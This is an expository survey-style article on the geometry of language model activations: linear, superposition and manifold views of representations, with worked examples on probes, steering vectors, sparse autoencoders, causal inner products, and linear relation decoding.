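# Testing the geometric assumptions of language model interpretability

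## Activation space and the three pictures of it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. To produce these probabilities, it computes long lists of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the branch that does this by studying the internal numbers and the weights that produce them.

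A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space with *d* dimensions, so researchers can ask where such points lie, which way they move when "Tuesday" in the text becomes "Wednesday", and whether they trace a line or a curve. Most methods for reading or changing a model's internal state rely on assumptions about this geometry. A common assumption is that each concept corresponds to a direction. Many people add that a model uses far more of these directions than the space has dimensions. A more recent proposal is that the states for a concept lie on a smooth curve or surface. None of these ideas has been proved to hold in general, and what holds for one model, layer or concept may fail for another.

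### From a word to a prediction

Most language models are transformers. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) uses the prompt "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" to make a model guess an hour. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. For simplicity, we treat each word here as one token. The model then looks up each token in a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. The row for "Wednesday" is its token embedding, and it is the same in every sentence.

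That row is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The description comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector that the model computes at one layer for one token position is an activation, and the space in which a layer's activations lie is its activation space. Apart from a rescaling step, each layer does this:

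activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token embedding and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head compares a vector computed at the current position with vectors computed at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights. It then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current residual stream. At "Wednesday", heads can bring in the fact that a train is leaving, and at "around" they can bring in the day. Each head works in a comparatively small part of the space, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

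The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. Its hidden units are called neurons. In the standard design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's scalar activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. Some newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated variant. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain 100 neurons for every residual stream dimension available to carry their output to later layers.

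After the last layer, the model uses the final vector at "around" to compute one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get exactly the same model. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, however, so the neurons' axes do have a special status, which researchers call a privileged basis.

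### Directions, angles and three tools

Three dimensions are enough to show the geometry. Let an activation be *h* = (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Let *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) be a direction, represented by a vector of length 1. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so *h*·*u* = 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. This is how far *h* extends along *u*. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, here 2/3. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are orthogonal, or at right angles.

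Let *v* = (0.8, −0.6, 0). The dot product *u*·*v* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so *u* and *v* are orthogonal, and *h*·*v* is 1. Adding 3*u* to *h* gives (3.8, 3.4, 2), which raises the reading along *u* from 2 to 5 and leaves the reading along *v* at 1. It also unintentionally raises the reading along *w* = (1, 0, 0) from 2 to 3.8, because *w* has a cosine of 0.6 with *u*. All the combinations of *u* and *v* form a subspace, here the plane of points whose last entry is zero.

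Two random directions in 4,096-dimensional space are typically nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 1/64 in size. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this weakened an earlier line of evidence, which had found nearly orthogonal vectors for unrelated concepts, because random concepts also have nearly orthogonal vectors.

Three tools recur throughout the literature, and dot products and sums are most of what goes into them.

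- A linear probe is a classifier or regression that a researcher trains on labelled activations to read off a property, such as the day of the week, from weighted sums of an activation's entries.
- Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, usually by adding a multiple of one vector, as in the step from *h* to *h* + 3*u*. A popular recipe for such a steering vector is the average activation for texts with the wanted property minus the average for texts without it.
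- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries of 131,072 directions for Llama-3-8B, 32 for every dimension of its residual stream.

### The weekday in each picture

In the linear picture, a feature (a property of the input that the model represents) corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space. For example, each day of the week has its own direction. An activation's dot product with the Wednesday direction measures how strongly it expresses Wednesday, and adding that direction to the activation pushes the model towards Wednesday. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which has several versions that differ greatly in strength.

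In superposition, features are still directions, but there are many more of them than dimensions. An activation *x* is a sum *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ, where the *f*s are the *m* feature directions and nearly all of the coefficients *a* are zero for any given token. So many directions cannot all be orthogonal. The Wednesday direction therefore overlaps a little with the directions for many unrelated features, and a reading along it includes small contributions from them, like the drift along *w* above. This works as long as few features are active at once.

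In the manifold picture, the seven days lie on a closed curve in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday, while temperatures would lie on a curve with two ends. Seven independently chosen directions would not represent the order of the days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses the weekdays as its running example and connects the curve's shape to the model's behaviour. A model asked which day comes four days after Monday should put most of its probability on Friday and spread the rest over nearby days such as Thursday and Saturday. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for weekdays, temperature and other concepts, and found curved arrangements in which nearby points had similar meanings.

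In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension near every point, which rules out crossings and cusps. Interpretability papers often use the word for any curved, low-dimensional shape. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this looser use in a footnote, calling the word partly convention and "partly hope".

These pictures are less opposed than the arguments about them suggest. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of a few points, each from a different manifold. The linear picture is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. A linear probe with two outputs can also read a position on a ring, because the ring lies in a plane. The pictures differ when one changes an activation. If the days of the week form a ring, a straight step from Monday to Thursday passes through the inside, where the model's own activations may never fall.

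### Four objects under one name

Papers on "the geometry of representations" may be about any of four things.

The token embedding table is a finite set of fixed vectors, one per vocabulary entry, that don't depend on context. The activations at a layer form a far larger set of points, one for each position in every possible text. The activations for one concept are a small, deliberately chosen part of that set. For example, Gupta and colleagues averaged over sentence templates to get seven points, one for each day of the week. A single neuron gives one number per token, measured along an axis that the architecture determines.

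Evidence about one of these does not carry over to another. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a wide residual stream, the token embeddings concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions and leave most of the rest free for later layers to use. A strange shape in the embedding table could vanish by layer 20, or a new one could appear. Similarly, a model can have polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs, and still have clean directions that run at an angle to the neuron axes. Two layers of the same model can also differ. Lee and colleagues note that the main mathematical arguments for linear structure apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

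### Why a false assumption is hard to notice

The tools don't show when their assumptions fail, because each produces a result either way. Fitting a linear probe always yields a direction, and training a sparse autoencoder always yields a dictionary. Gupta and colleagues built their weekday ring by fitting a smooth closed curve through seven averages, and such a curve exists whatever the model does between the days.

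Good reconstruction scores are also poor evidence for the superposition picture, because a sparse autoencoder can score well and still miss most of the true features even when that picture is correct. Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations in 100 dimensions, which they built from 3,200 known feature directions so that the superposition picture was true by construction. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four reached an explained variance of 0.71 (where 1 is perfect reconstruction), but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

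This matters in practice because people want to use interpretability tools to check models for deception and other hidden behaviour. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that current tools aim at accurate reconstruction or human readability and offer no guarantees about what they miss.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts from a claim that could be wrong. "Some features are directions" hardly qualifies, because any feature that isn't a direction can be dismissed as not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose that a claim should specify the model, the location within it, the feature and the dataset. It should also state whether the feature can be read from the activations or whether the model uses it to produce its output. A probe can support only the claim that the feature is readable, so an intervention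 is needed to show that the model uses it.

The claim also needs to be tested against a rival claim that could fit the results better, and the experiment needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A simple probe still predicted the sentiment of film reviews with more than trivial accuracy. Randomising the weights shows how much of a result comes from the architecture and the text alone, and shuffling the labels shows how much a probe can fit just because it is flexible. For steering, random vectors of the same length show what any change of that size would do.

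In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each dictionary entry, and the score measured how well the description predicted where the entry was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced the token embeddings with fresh noise at every occurrence. The autoencoders may still have been describing real structure, since text may have sparse structure of its own that random layers pass along. In that case, the score is little evidence of what the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues got a similar result when they held parts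 of the autoencoder at or near random values. The interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 with full training.

At least one method passes the control. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder variant for finding sparse connections in the computation as well as sparse activations. The connections were substantially sparser in trained networks than in random ones.

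One experiment on the weekday ring illustrates all the requirements. It tested the claim that positions between two days stand for times of day against the rival claim that the model has seven separate states with nothing meaningful in between. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation at "Wednesday" along the ring towards a neighbouring day, the hour the model predicted hardly changed. For comparison, they made equally large moves in a random direction and along the part of the difference between late and early times that lies off the ring. The late–early move shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore does represent the time of day in a form it uses, and the experiment was able to detect it, but this representation does not lie on the ring.

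## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The linear representation hypothesis became a standard premise of interpretability research within about two years. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many papers justify a linear method by citing the hypothesis without testing it, and they don't all mean the same thing by it.

The idea predates the name "linear representation hypothesis". In 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that in the word vectors of an early language model, "king" minus "queen" was roughly equal to "man" minus "woman". Adding the same gender vector could therefore turn "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". How often such arithmetic works depends on the test. With GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, it reportedly gave the right answer for 75% of analogies on an earlier test, but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark.

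### All features, or some

The modern wording of the hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. This wording doesn't specify whether the hypothesis covers every feature. Lewis Smith pointed out the ambiguity in 2024 and distinguished a strong version, in which all the features networks use are directions, from a weak version, in which some are.

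A single counterexample would refute the strong version, and researchers have proposed several, including the circle in which some models represent the days of the week. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because one confirmed direction makes it true. Researchers can also make a failed case fit by redefining the feature. For example, in a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were poor at telling black stones from white but very good at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's. Each new language model also has new activation spaces, where earlier results may not hold.

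People who invoke the weak version usually need a stronger claim than it makes. To justify a linear probe for deception, for example, they need deception itself to be represented linearly, and finding directions for sentiment or gender doesn't establish that.

### Features with more than one dimension

Chris Olah argued in a 2024 note that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes such a feature as a *k*-dimensional subspace of activation space, with a direction as the case *k* = 1.

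Two one-dimensional features together also span a plane, so not every two-dimensional pattern needs to be described as a single multidimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) therefore calls a multidimensional feature irreducible only if it doesn't break down into lower-dimensional features that are independent of each other or never occur together.

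Whether the weekday ring refutes the strong version thus depends on what counts as linear. A ring needs more than one direction, but it fits in a plane, so it is compatible with a strong version that allows planes. Any arrangement of activations fits in the whole space, however, so a version that allows *k*-dimensional subspaces has content only if *k* is small and the researcher fixes it in advance.

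### Three meanings of "linear"

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) found that "linear" has three meanings in the literature, even when it describes the representation of a single concept.

- **Subspace:** the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all lie along one line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
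- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They connected the three with a theory of the model's last step. There, the model has a final activation *λ* for the text so far and a fixed unembedding vector *γ*(*y*) for every token *y* in the vocabulary. The logit of *y* is the dot product *λ*·*γ*(*y*). It follows from the softmax function that

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = *λ*·(*γ*(queen) − *γ*(king)).

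If the differences for all male–female pairs point in one direction *g*, then the log odds for every pair are a positive multiple of *λ*·*g*, so *g* is a linear probe for gender. The subspace reading therefore implies the measurement reading.

Intervening on a concept requires a second vector, *s*. Adding *s* to *λ* shifts the log odds of "queen" over "king" by *s*·(*γ*(queen) − *γ*(king)), so *s* must have a positive dot product with *g*. It must also have a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that should stay the same. Park and colleagues require this for causally separable concepts, meaning those that can vary independently. Gender and English–French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

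For example, let the gender direction be *g* = (1, 0) and the language direction be *f* = (0.6, 0.8). Steering with *g* would also push the output towards French, since *g*·*f* = 0.6. Steering with *s* = (0.8, −0.6) would change the gender without changing the language, since *s*·*g* = 0.8 and *s*·*f* = 0. The best vector for reading gender is therefore different from the best vector for changing it.

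In LLaMA-2-7B, the word-pair differences lined up for 26 of the 27 concepts tested. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. These results and the theory behind them concern only the final layer.

### The causal inner product

Whether *g* and *f* are orthogonal depends on how one measures angles, and training doesn't determine which measure to use. For any invertible matrix *A*, one can replace every *γ* with *Aγ* and every *λ* with *A*⁻ᵀ*λ*, where *A*⁻ᵀ is the inverse of *A* with its rows and columns swapped. The two matrices cancel in the dot product, so every logit stays the same, but the angles between the *γ*s generally change. The training loss depends only on the output probabilities, so it is the same for both sets of angles.

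Park and colleagues solved this by choosing a new inner product, a generalised dot product that defines lengths and angles. They call an inner product causal if it makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal. Finding one directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. They instead assumed that knowing the value of a randomly drawn vocabulary word on one concept helps little in predicting its value on a separable one. For instance, knowing that a word is French hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman.

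This assumption narrows the choice to a family of inner products with one free parameter per dimension. Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among them and used the simplest:

⟨*g*, *f*⟩ = *g*ᵀ Cov(*γ*)⁻¹ *f*

Here Cov(*γ*) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The formula is equivalent to whitening the vectors (stretching and squeezing the space until they vary equally in every direction) and then taking the ordinary dot product.

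The formula gives the same answer for all versions of the model that differ only by replacing every *γ* with *Aγ*, because the covariance matrix becomes *A* Cov(*γ*) *A*ᵀ and the *A*s cancel. If the inner product is causal, the vector for reading a concept and the vector for changing it also coincide after whitening. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same transformation.

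Most pairs among the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under this inner product. The exceptions mostly made sense. For example, concepts about verbs overlapped with each other, and capitalisation overlapped with several of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to features with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. They reasoned that making the output more likely to be about an animal should not change the relative odds of a mammal and a bird. From this they derived that the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the vector for "animal". They tested this on the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, using 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words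 in a hierarchy. The cosines were close to zero, as predicted.

### The random-vector objection

Satvik Golechha and Nandi objected that the test would have produced orthogonality anyway. In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024), they ran the same code on made-up categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots looked much like those for animals, as did a plot for joy and sadness, which they had expected to point in opposite directions.

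With Lucius Bushnaq, they gave a fuller argument in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024). It has two parts.

- **High dimension:** random vectors are nearly orthogonal anyway. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, their cosines are typically about 0.02 in size.
- **Whitening:** the transformation pushes the token vectors towards being orthogonal to each other. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make them exactly orthogonal, and every invented hierarchy would pass the test.

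A vocabulary of three tokens can show the second effect. Suppose that whitening has turned the tokens into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and that we call all three "bleggs" and the first a special kind of blegg. The average blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the special kind minus the average is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The dot product of these two vectors is zero, although the category is meaningless. The effect is only approximate in Gemma-2B, because it has about 256,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. However, the researchers found the same geometry with random, untrained unembedding vectors.

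In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines but disputed the emotion result, because the plot used no estimate of the joy vector. With an estimated joy vector, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times the typical random value. A positive cosine is unsurprising if both vectors share a component for emotion in general.

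Park and colleagues also added three controls to the paper, which differ greatly in value.

The first control replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosines moved far from zero, and Park took this as evidence that high dimension alone did not explain the result. Lee and colleagues rightly doubt this. The control would have produced cosines far from zero in any high-dimensional space, where a category vector *c* and an unrelated parent vector *r* of equal length are nearly orthogonal, so the cosine between *c* − *r* and *r* is about −0.71.

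The second control shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which destroyed their meaning but kept every mammal on the list of animals. The cosines stayed near zero, which supports the objection because the original test gave the same result for meaningless categories.

For the third control, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so the words used for a category were no longer a subset of those used for its parent. The cosines for the shuffled vectors fell to around −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed near zero. Of the three controls, only this one separates real categories from meaningless ones.

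A shuffled category's vector is mostly sampling noise, and two different samples share only part of that noise. For simple averages of random vectors, this alone gives a cosine of about −0.24 when the child category is half the size of its parent and −0.16 when it is a quarter of the size. The real vectors don't show this drop because the words in a category share a component large enough to outweigh the noise. This is good evidence that "animal" has a direction in the unembedding space, but weaker evidence that training arranges hierarchies at right angles.

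Park's reply doesn't address the earlier result that vectors for causally separable concepts are nearly orthogonal, which would also be expected of unrelated vectors. The exceptions are more informative, because vectors for related concepts overlap more, and random vectors would not show this pattern.

### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues turn their requirement that a claim name its model, location, feature and dataset into a formal definition. It adds a loss function, which measures errors, and a tolerance *ε* for the average error over a distribution of inputs. Let *h*(*x*) be the activation for input *x*, and *y*(*x*) the correct value of the feature. The model linearly represents the feature there if some matrix *W* and vector *b* satisfy

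average over *x* of loss(*W h*(*x*) + *b*, *y*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*.

For example, one could claim that a linear probe can predict the day of the week, with an error rate of at most 5%, from Llama-3.1-8B's layer 19 activations at the last token of sentences about train times. This claim might be false, but that would not refute similar claims about layer 5 or about months.

The average has to cover the whole distribution, not just the examples used to fit the probe. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 4,000 activations perfectly, including random labels. The tolerance also has to be strict, because the probe that predicted film-review sentiment from a randomly initialised BERT would meet a loose one.

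The inequality covers only how a representation forms, which is the step from the input to the activation. To test how the model uses the representation, the step from the activation to the output, Lee and colleagues require a specified intervention and a check that the output changes as a different value of the feature would imply. For instance, if a researcher changes the feature's value from Wednesday to Thursday, the model should answer "Friday" when asked about the following day.

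A model can pass the formation test and fail the use test, because later layers may not use information that a probe can extract. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong change. The definition also doesn't require a comparison with nonlinear alternatives, so a linear probe can meet the tolerance even when a curve would describe the activations better.

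Formation is also a weaker requirement than Park and colleagues' measurement reading, because a trained probe can use anything that correlates with the feature. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a gender probe could learn to detect French, whereas a direction computed from word pairs such as "king" and "queen" would not include that correlation.

### Probes and displacements

Lee and colleagues also suggest that the three readings can be unified at any layer, without Park and colleagues' theory of the last layer. If *v* is the direction for a feature, one can read the feature as *h*·*v* and change it by adding *αv* to *h*, which raises that value by *α* times the squared length of *v*. This is correct, but it uses the same vector to read the feature and to change it. Yao and colleagues argue that the two tasks require different kinds of object, even though a computer stores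 both as lists of *d* numbers.

The difference appears when one changes coordinates. Suppose that every activation *h* becomes *h*′ = *Ah* + *t*, where *A* is an invertible matrix and *t* a constant vector. A displacement, such as a steering vector, is a difference between two activations. The constant cancels, so the displacement becomes

*v*′ = *Av*.

A probe is a rule for turning activations into numbers. For its readings to stay the same, its weights must become

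*w*′ = *A*⁻ᵀ*w*,

since then *w*′·*Ah* = *w*·*h*. If *t* isn't zero, the probe's constant term must also change, by −*w*′·*t*.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let *t* be zero and let *A* map (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*, *y*), which slants the space sideways. Probe weights (*a*, *b*) must then become (*a*, *b* − *a*) to give the same output.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation *h* | (2, 3) | (5, 3) |
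| Displacement *u* | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Displacement *v* | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Probe *p* | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probe *q* | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Reading of *p* | 2 | 2 |
| Reading of *q* | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine of *u* and *v* | 0 | 0.71 |
| Cosine of *v* and *q* | 1 | 0.71 |

Both probes give the same readings as before, as would any other probe. Steering also has the same effect. Adding *v* raises the reading of *q* from 3 to 4 in both coordinate systems. But *u* and *v* are no longer orthogonal, and the displacement *v* and the probe *q*, which began as the same pair of numbers, now point in different directions. Transforming *q* as though it were a displacement would have turned it into (1, 1), which gives a reading of 8 instead of 3.

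Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule can turn every probe into a nonzero displacement consistently across all invertible changes of coordinates. An inner product gives a rule that is consistent only across changes of coordinates that preserve the inner product. This is why Park and colleagues needed one to turn their reading directions into steering vectors. A researcher who computes the cosine between a probe and a steering vector, or steers with the probe's weights, has also chosen an inner product, often without saying so.

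One study can also use the same list of numbers in different ways. In their 2024 work on how models refuse harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues computed a single difference between average activations. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and also removed its direction from activations, where its length doesn't matter. Both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues object that the paper reports them as evidence for one "refusal direction" although they concern different mathematical objects.

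### What survives a change of coordinates

The significance of a geometric finding therefore depends on which changes of coordinates we consider harmless. Yao and colleagues compare three groups of them. Affine maps allow any invertible matrix *A* and any shift *t*. Similarities allow only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling. Isometries are similarities without the scaling. Similarities preserve every property that affine maps preserve, and isometries preserve every property that similarities preserve.

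| Change of coordinates | What survives |
|---|---|
| Affine maps | Probe readings (with adjusted weights and constant), exact rank, the dimension of a subspace, whether one subspace contains another |
| Similarities | Also cosines, angles, orthogonality, leading principal components, nearest neighbours, estimates of intrinsic dimension from neighbour distances |
| Isometries | Also lengths, distances, the size of a steering vector, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error |

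Any affine map also preserves the true dimension of a smooth surface. Estimates of it from a finite sample can change, because stretching the space changes which points are neighbours.

None of the basic versions of the hypothesis needs an inner product, since affine maps preserve lines, planes and probe readings. Much of the usual evidence does need one, because it consists of cosines and distances. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a similar result from 2024, a theorem that under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that give the same output probabilities or in none of them.

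Sometimes the architecture allows a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's output. An attention head compares positions by taking dot products between the current position's query vector and the key vectors of the positions it can attend to. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix *Λ* and all keys by *Λ*⁻ᵀ leaves every dot product the same but can change the cosines between keys. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their position. These models allow fewer such changes, but one can still stretch some planes more than others, which alters cosines.

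This can affect practical methods such as KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys based on the cosines between them. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff performs well, but they show that it could discard different keys in two copies of a model that compute the same function. They propose instead measuring how much swapping one key for another would change the attention scores, which gives the same result in both copies.

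Changing the coordinates of queries and keys doesn't affect the residual stream, so the freedom to do so is no objection to comparing residual stream activations by cosine. The freedom to rotate the whole residual stream is no objection either, since rotations preserve cosines. Stretching it unevenly would generally change the model, because the rescaling step divides each activation by a measure of its overall size.

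Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about the particular set of weights people use, whatever the angles in an equivalent copy. To claim anything more general, a researcher would have to retrain the model from different random starting points and show that the angles stay the same, which they say researchers rarely do.

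## Evidence for and against linear directions

Most of the original experiments on linear directions were run before 2025 on models that are small by today's standards. Retests confirmed some of their results and changed how researchers interpret others.

The oldest of these experiments test word analogies, such as getting from "king" to "queen" by adding a gender vector. GloVe scored much lower on the larger benchmark, which Lee and colleagues identify as BATS from 2016. This suggests that success depended heavily on which relations the test included. The word vectors also don't depend on context, so the results are closer to evidence about a token embedding table than about activations.

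### Othello and the choice of feature

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a GPT-style transformer that learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes recovered the state of the board from the model's activations more accurately than linear probes did, which looked like evidence against linear directions.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reached the opposite conclusion by changing the labels. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes were 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black from white, but reached 99% by the fourth layer at distinguishing the current player's stones from the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar accuracy for the new labels, rising from 90.8% to 99.5% with depth.

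Both results can be true of the same activations. Let *m* be +1 for a stone that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's stone. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A stone is black when *m* × *t* is +1 and white when it is −1. Suppose a linear probe computes *αm* + *βt* + *c*, which should be positive for black stones and negative for white ones. Its outputs for the two black cases, where (*m*, *t*) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), add up to 2*c*, and so do its outputs for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Since 2*c* can't be both positive and negative, no such probe exists, even though *m* and *t* together determine the colour.

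The strong version of the hypothesis is consistent with this case only if the model doesn't use colour as a feature. That is plausible, because whether a move is legal depends only on which stones belong to the player moving and which belong to the opponent. The 2023 work also found that adding vectors for "mine" and "yours" to the activations changed the model's moves as expected, so the model does use the distinction between "mine" and "yours".

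*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar board features. This is good evidence that such models represent the board, but the similarity alone doesn't show that they do so linearly.

### Facts as linear maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether models retrieve facts linearly. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let *s* be the activation at the end of "Miles Davis" in some middle layer, and *o* the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute *o* from *s* in a very nonlinear way. The researchers approximated this computation with

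*o* ≈ *βWs* + *b*.

To find *W*, they took eight example subjects and measured how a tiny change in each entry of *s* would change each entry of *o*. They averaged the resulting matrices of slopes and chose *b* to match. The number *β*, 2.25 for the model GPT-J, corrects for slopes that are too shallow. If the true computation were strongly curved, the slopes would differ from one musician to the next, and their average would fail for new musicians.

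Such a map also gives a direction for each instrument. Apart from the final rescaling step, the logit of "trumpet" is the dot product of *o* with the unembedding vector *γ*(trumpet), so the map yields a probe for "trumpet" with weights *βW*ᵀ*γ*(trumpet).

The researchers scored each map on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map's top answer matches the model's. Causality is the share of cases in which editing *s* with the inverted map made the model give a different, chosen answer. They found maps that were faithful for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations. For companies and their CEOs, no linear method they tried exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

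Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B.

| Relation | Faithfulness | Subjects per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person – sport | 0.95 | 63.6 |
| Landmark – continent | 0.92 | 189.4 |
| Country – capital | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| Star – constellation | 0.47 | 11.7 |
| Person – father | 0.07 | 1.0 |
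| Company – CEO | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The figure for capitals is rough, because it rests on fewer than ten test countries.

### Does frequency explain the difference?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training data. They counted how often the subject and object of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared together in the text used to train OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they did this at eight points during training. Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency.

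A relation counted as nearly perfectly linear if its causality was above 0.9. Relations consistently reached this level once their subjects and objects had co-occurred, on average, about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. It made little difference whether the co-occurrences came early or late in training. Some relations with fewer co-occurrences were also linear.

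A model can learn facts that appear infrequently in its training data. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, but causality was only 44%.

Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linearity. To show that, they would have had to train new models on text with altered frequencies, which was too expensive. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3-7B, where co-occurrence correlated with faithfulness at only 0.46. This figure isn't directly comparable with Merullo and colleagues' because the studies used different scores, ways of counting and kinds of correlation, but the newer result leaves more room for other explanations.

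One possible factor is salience, meaning how strongly the subject alone evokes the answer. Rohweder and colleagues gave the model the prompt "[subject] is known for", which mentions no relation, and used a linear approximation to measure how highly the subject's activation ranked the answer to each relation. This ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations, and the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.74 across seven models. Salience and frequency may reflect the same cause, since a country that texts often mention with its capital is likely to evoke that capital.

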